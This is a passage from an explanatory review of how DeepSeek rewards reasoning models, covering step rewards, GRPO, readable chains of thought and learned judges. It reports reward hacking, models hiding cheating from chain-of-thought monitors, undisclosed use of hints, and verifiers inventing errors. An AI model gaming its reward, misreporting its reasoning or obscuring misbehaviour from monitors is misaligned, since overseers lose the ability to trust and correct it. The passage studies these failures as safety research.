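"Inevitably" is too strong for the published evidence. Step rewards helped in both of Wang's earlier papers, and the unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues did better than answer checking on one model. But those runs were far smaller than R1-Zero's, and a longer run gives a model more chances to exploit flaws in its reward. The hacking that DeepSeek documents involves a helpfulness model that scores finished responses, so it shows a danger of learned rewards in general rather than of step scoring in particular.

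The DeepSeek-R1 paper contains no controlled comparison involving PRMs. DeepSeek reports that the benefits of PRMs were limited relative to the computation they required "in our experiments", but gives no numbers. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists no table or figure on PRMs either. DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide a search, and adds that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

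### Step rewards without a separate reward model

There is also a theoretical reply, from Sullivan and Koller (2026) in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, that GRPO already rewards steps. Sampled answers to the same question often begin with the same words, and a GRPO update adds up these answers' advantages on their shared opening. The total is the same as if GRPO had given the opening its own reward, equal to the average outcome of the answers that continue from it. If four answers share an opening and three of them are right, the opening's reward is 0.75. Math-Shepherd's soft label is calculated the same way, except that here the model being trained writes the completions.

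In the earlier example, if the two answers open with exactly the same step and get outcome rewards of 1 and 0, their advantages of 1 and −1 cancel on that step. The sound opening is not penalised after all, and training raises or lowers the probability of only the parts where the answers differ.

The proof assumes that each batch of answers is used for a single update and that every token in a group has equal weight. R1-Zero's training did not quite meet the first assumption, because it split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 successive updates. The size of the effect also depends on how much text the answers share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six answers, 99.8% of the groups had some of the required overlap. A few shared words can be enough to meet that requirement, though the overlap grew during training. Once an answer diverges from the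 others, all its remaining tokens still get the plain outcome reward.

The hidden step rewards are also flawed because they count a shared opening once for each answer that contains it. A few failures can therefore make the model less likely to produce an opening that also led to the best answer in the group. Dividing the contribution of each stretch of text by the number of answers that share it corrects this. In four training runs on two small models, the change raised average accuracy in three and lowered it slightly in the fourth.

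Other work adds a step signal explicitly. *GRPO-VPS* (Jingyi Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into segments and, after each one, measures the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. If a segment raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5, its tokens get 1.2 × 0.3, or 0.36, added to their outcome advantage. The method needs no sampled continuations. The experiments also include a small version of the comparison missing from the R1 paper, in which GRPO takes its reward from Skywork-o1-PRM, a public PRM. The table shows average percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests.

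| Reward used in GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0 | 51.2 |
| Learned PRM | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Final answer and change in probability | 43.6 | 52.3 |

The learned PRM did about as well as checking the answer, which fits DeepSeek's view that PRMs are not worth the overhead. These runs used only 7,500 training problems, so they provide little evidence about reward hacking at R1's scale. Combining the step signal with the outcome reward did slightly better and shortened the answers by 11% to 14%, but the step signal only works as a supplement. In a test on MATH, accuracy was 68.8% with the outcome reward alone, 72.0% with both, and 50.1% with the step signal alone.

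Like Math-Shepherd's labels, both of these step signals reward text that makes the known answer more likely, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

### Readable reasoning and human oversight

R1-Zero was free to reason in any way that led to correct answers, and its reasoning was often hard to read. For example, it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way, and had people check the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples before reinforcement learning. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

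After fine-tuning on the examples rewritten for readability, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of that dataset. Later training raised the score to 79.8% in the finished R1, but on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad test, R1 scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. Several things changed between the two models, so the gap can't be attributed to readability alone. DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, where it kept the language consistent, left mathematics performance about the same and made coding slightly worse.

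The best-known feature of R1-Zero is what DeepSeek calls its "aha moment". Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and began to re-examine its steps. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model discovered for itself. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200 and reports that length and accuracy both jumped at that point, so the longer limit may partly explain the timing.

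Zichen Liu and colleagues dispute that these self-corrections were new. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), they found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already writes them before any reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in answer length to GRPO. Its original formula averages over the tokens of each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

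DeepSeek concedes part of this, acknowledging in its paper that the base model had seen a large amount of reasoning text and that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had not added them on purpose. As a check, it used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have learned from that model's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning clearly adds something, but the test does not show that self-correction was absent beforehand, since the model could have learned it from ordinary mathematical writing, where people also correct themselves. Most likely, training made existing self-correction far more frequent and more useful, much as DeepSeekMath's training had made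 correct answers more frequent.

One argument for leaving a model's written reasoning unrewarded is that rewarding it can stop it from showing overseers what the model is actually doing. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), used one model to read another's chain of thought and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Process supervision carries the same risk if the reward depends on how the steps look to a judge.

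In training R1, DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety reward model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. This can remove harmful content from the reasoning, but it also rewards the model for making its reasoning look harmless.

Even when no reward has shaped a model's written reasoning, it may leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, R1 mentioned it in its chain of thought only 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time.

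R1's style makes this easier to overlook. R1 tends to reason as "I" because DeepSeek thought users would find this more engaging, whereas R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model during peer review. The January 2026 revision of the R1 paper warns that the first-person style may lead to "unwarranted trust", and says that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

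## Learned judges for answers that no rule can check

The rule-based rewards behind R1 need a known answer or a set of test cases. Essays, descriptions of photographs and mathematical proofs have neither, because many different texts would be acceptable and no simple program can identify them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a learned judge can supply feedback on such work, but that its scores are only a proxy for what the developers want. Anyone who trains on those scores needs to know how often the judge is wrong. Wang co-wrote one paper that measures this for questions about images and another that trains a better judge for general questions.

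### VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of images

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 items, each with an image, a question and two answers. The judge has to pick the answer that people consider better, so guessing scores 50%. Wang, listed at Peking University, is the sixth of the twelve authors.

For 932 of the items, the team started from existing datasets of paired answers. Some of these items concern general requests, and most test for hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture. Four small models each judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order to limit position bias. The team kept the 3,785 pairs for which every model's majority verdict was wrong, then removed those with wrong labels, ambiguous answers or poor images. The other 318 items test reasoning. Commercial models answered exam and mathematics questions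 that include pictures, GPT-4o drafted a verdict on each pair of answers, and the team checked the verdicts by hand.

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 16 models they tested.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 53.9 |
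| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |

The best closed models scored only about 12 points above chance, and the best open model about 4. Some models scored far below 50% because of how the pairs were selected. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four small models whose mistakes determined which pairs were kept, and the larger open models evidently make many of the same mistakes. On randomly chosen pairs from the same kinds of task, Gemini models scored above 95%. The benchmark therefore measures how judges handle hard cases, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

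Li and colleagues conclude that judges have more trouble with visual perception than with reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose wrongly on 67.9% of the pairs that depend on whether an object is in the picture, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But the small models filtered only the general and hallucination pairs, and that filtering made those pairs harder. Gemini-1.5-Pro did better on hallucination pairs than on reasoning pairs.

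Asking a judge several times and taking the majority raised GPT-4o's score from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points between one vote and five. This is probably because majority voting helps a judge that is usually right and hurts one that is usually wrong. With three votes, a judge that is right 60% of the time on each try improves to 65%, while one that is right 40% of the time drops to 35%.

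Training a model specifically to judge helped more. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 38.2% to 47.4% when the model compared the two answers directly, and to 52.9%, barely above chance, when it scored each answer separately.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, report 81.7% for GPT-5 on the English items and an average of 81.3% over 25 languages. The best open model they tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored 83.5%, while GPT-5.2 scored 70.2% in their test. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower, which suggests that the two test set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. The reward model's training data also included four of the datasets that VL-RewardBench draws on. The team removed overlapping examples,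 but familiarity with the style of those datasets may still have helped.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the better answer always came first in the published evaluation of another judge, R1-Reward, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored perfectly. In their own run, R1-Reward scored 50.8% and often got stuck repeating itself without giving a usable verdict.

### DeepSeek-GRM

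*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge for general questions in text. Zijun Liu and Wang contributed equally as first authors. They started from a weakness of the usual scalar reward model, which outputs the same single number each time it reads an answer, so running it again adds nothing. A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, and the judgment can differ each time the model is sampled.

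DeepSeek-GRM receives a question and one or more answers. It first writes principles, which are the criteria that matter for that question, then critiques the answers against them, and finally scores each answer from 1 to 10.

A preliminary experiment suggested that the quality of the principles matters. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o judged 76.1% of cases correctly without principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% with principles that had already led to a correct verdict. Gemma-2-27B, the open Google model on which the main version of DeepSeek-GRM is based, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same conditions. The last figure for each model is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the correct verdicts to choose the principles. Still, the results gave them a reason to train the judge to write better principles.

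Training has two stages. In the first, an existing model judges each example three times. The developers discard the wrong judgments, along with any example that the model judged correctly all three times, and fine-tune on the rest. For some examples, they also tell the model which answer is best and keep its judgment if it agrees. When given this hint, the model sometimes skipped the real analysis, especially on reasoning questions.

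The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. If answer j is the known best answer and Sᵢ is the judge's score for answer i, the reward is

r = 1 if Sⱼ > Sᵢ for every other answer i, and r = −1 otherwise.

If the second of three answers is the best, scores of 6, 8 and 7 give a reward of 1, while scores of 6, 8 and 8 give −1 because of the tie. A single answer's score has to match its label, which is 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

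The judge is itself trained with a rule-based reward, which checks its verdicts against recorded preferences. This is also outcome supervision, because the judge earns the full reward for ranking the right answer first even if its critique invents a fault.

To use the judge, the developers shuffle the answers, sample k judgments and add up each answer's scores. If three judgments give two answers 7 and 6, 5 and 8, and 8 and 7, the totals are 20 and 21. The second answer wins, although two of the three judgments preferred the first, because the sum reflects the strength of each preference. The developers also trained a meta reward model to predict whether a judgment is correct. Of 32 judgments, only the 16 it rates highest count toward the totals.

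The table gives average accuracy on four sets of reward-model tests and, separately, accuracy on the one set with checkable answers. The scalar model started from the same base model and used compatible training data.

| Judge | Four sets | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 27B | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one greedy judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 judgments | 71.0 | 60.4 |
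| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 judgments with filter | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 57.6 |

DeepSeek-GRM passed GPT-4o only with the filter. The GPT-4o figure comes from published results and apparently involves no voting, so the comparison is not at equal compute. Most of the benefit came from the first eight judgments, which reached 72.0 with the filter. Leaving out the principles lowered the score for greedy judgments, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, from 69.9 to 67.5.

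The scalar model outperformed even the filtered version on checkable answers. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to examine such answers properly. The generative judge is also much slower than a scalar model of the same size, which makes it harder to use in large-scale reinforcement learning, although its repeated judgments can run in parallel. They say DeepSeek-GRM could serve as a process reward model, but they had barely explored this.

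The paper's ethics statement is one of the few places where Wang's papers address human oversight. Liu and colleagues write that "our approach does not aim to diminish human oversight". They recommend keeping people in the loop and see methods like theirs as a way to extend oversight to more cases. They also warn that automatically written principles can amplify biases in the training data. A written critique gives a person more to check than a number alone, but like R1's chain of thought, it may leave out the real reason for the verdict.

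### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checking of proofs

Seven months later, another DeepSeek team addressed the problem of judges that reach the right verdict for invented reasons in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Wang is not among its nine authors, though the first author, Zhihong Shao, had worked with Wang on *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath*. Shao, Luo and colleagues object to rewarding only final answers because faulty logic can reach a correct answer and many proofs have no final answer to check. They add that models trained this way often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws.

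They therefore trained a verifier, a language model that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematical experts scored sample proofs as training labels. If the verifier's report follows the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score for the proof and s′ is the verifier's.

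With this reward alone, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while listing errors that do not exist. The team therefore added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems are real and whether they justify the score. They trained it on experts' grades of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade so that inventing errors would lower the reward. The average grade for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the meta-verifier awarded those grades and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

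The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof generator, which writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. If both parts follow the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high when the generator's own score agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the assessment. If a proof deserves 0, a generator that admits this and explains the flaw well earns 0.24, while one that claims a perfect proof earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

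As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported problems. A proof received a low label only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest reports, and a label of 1 if it confirmed no reports at all. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Like Monte Carlo step labels, these labels come from repeated sampling, but each sample is an attempt to find a flaw in the proof rather than to reach a known answer.

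The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results are at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, because the model began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

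Human experts marked the final proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's scores. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a learned judge can remain useful under heavy optimization, at least in mathematics, where experts largely agree on what counts as an error.

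### DeepSeek's rewards in 2026

By 2024, DeepSeek was using a language model to judge answers to open-ended questions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 gave feedback on its own answers, with several votes per judgment. Using six votes raised its accuracy on one reward-model test from 87.0% to 89.6%. R1 still relied on scalar reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for its V4 models, which were available by April 23, 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes using rules or test cases when a program can check the result. Otherwise, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model guided by rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. GRPO remains the training algorithm.

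These rewards affect the released model indirectly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards suited to its field. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This step replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning in the company's earlier procedure.

In one test on formal mathematics, DeepSeek combined a learned judge with a computer check. The model wrote solutions in ordinary language and filtered them with the self-verification method from *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The surviving solutions guided a second attempt in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and only that check decided whether a proof counted.

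For open-ended tasks, which have no such final check, the model being trained also acts as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores "highly robust" and reduces the need for human labels, but gives no numbers in its description of the method.

A model that shares the judge's weights may also miss the same errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that an earlier proof generator, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Yang and colleagues describe a broader version of this risk, in which a model and its evaluator adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines.
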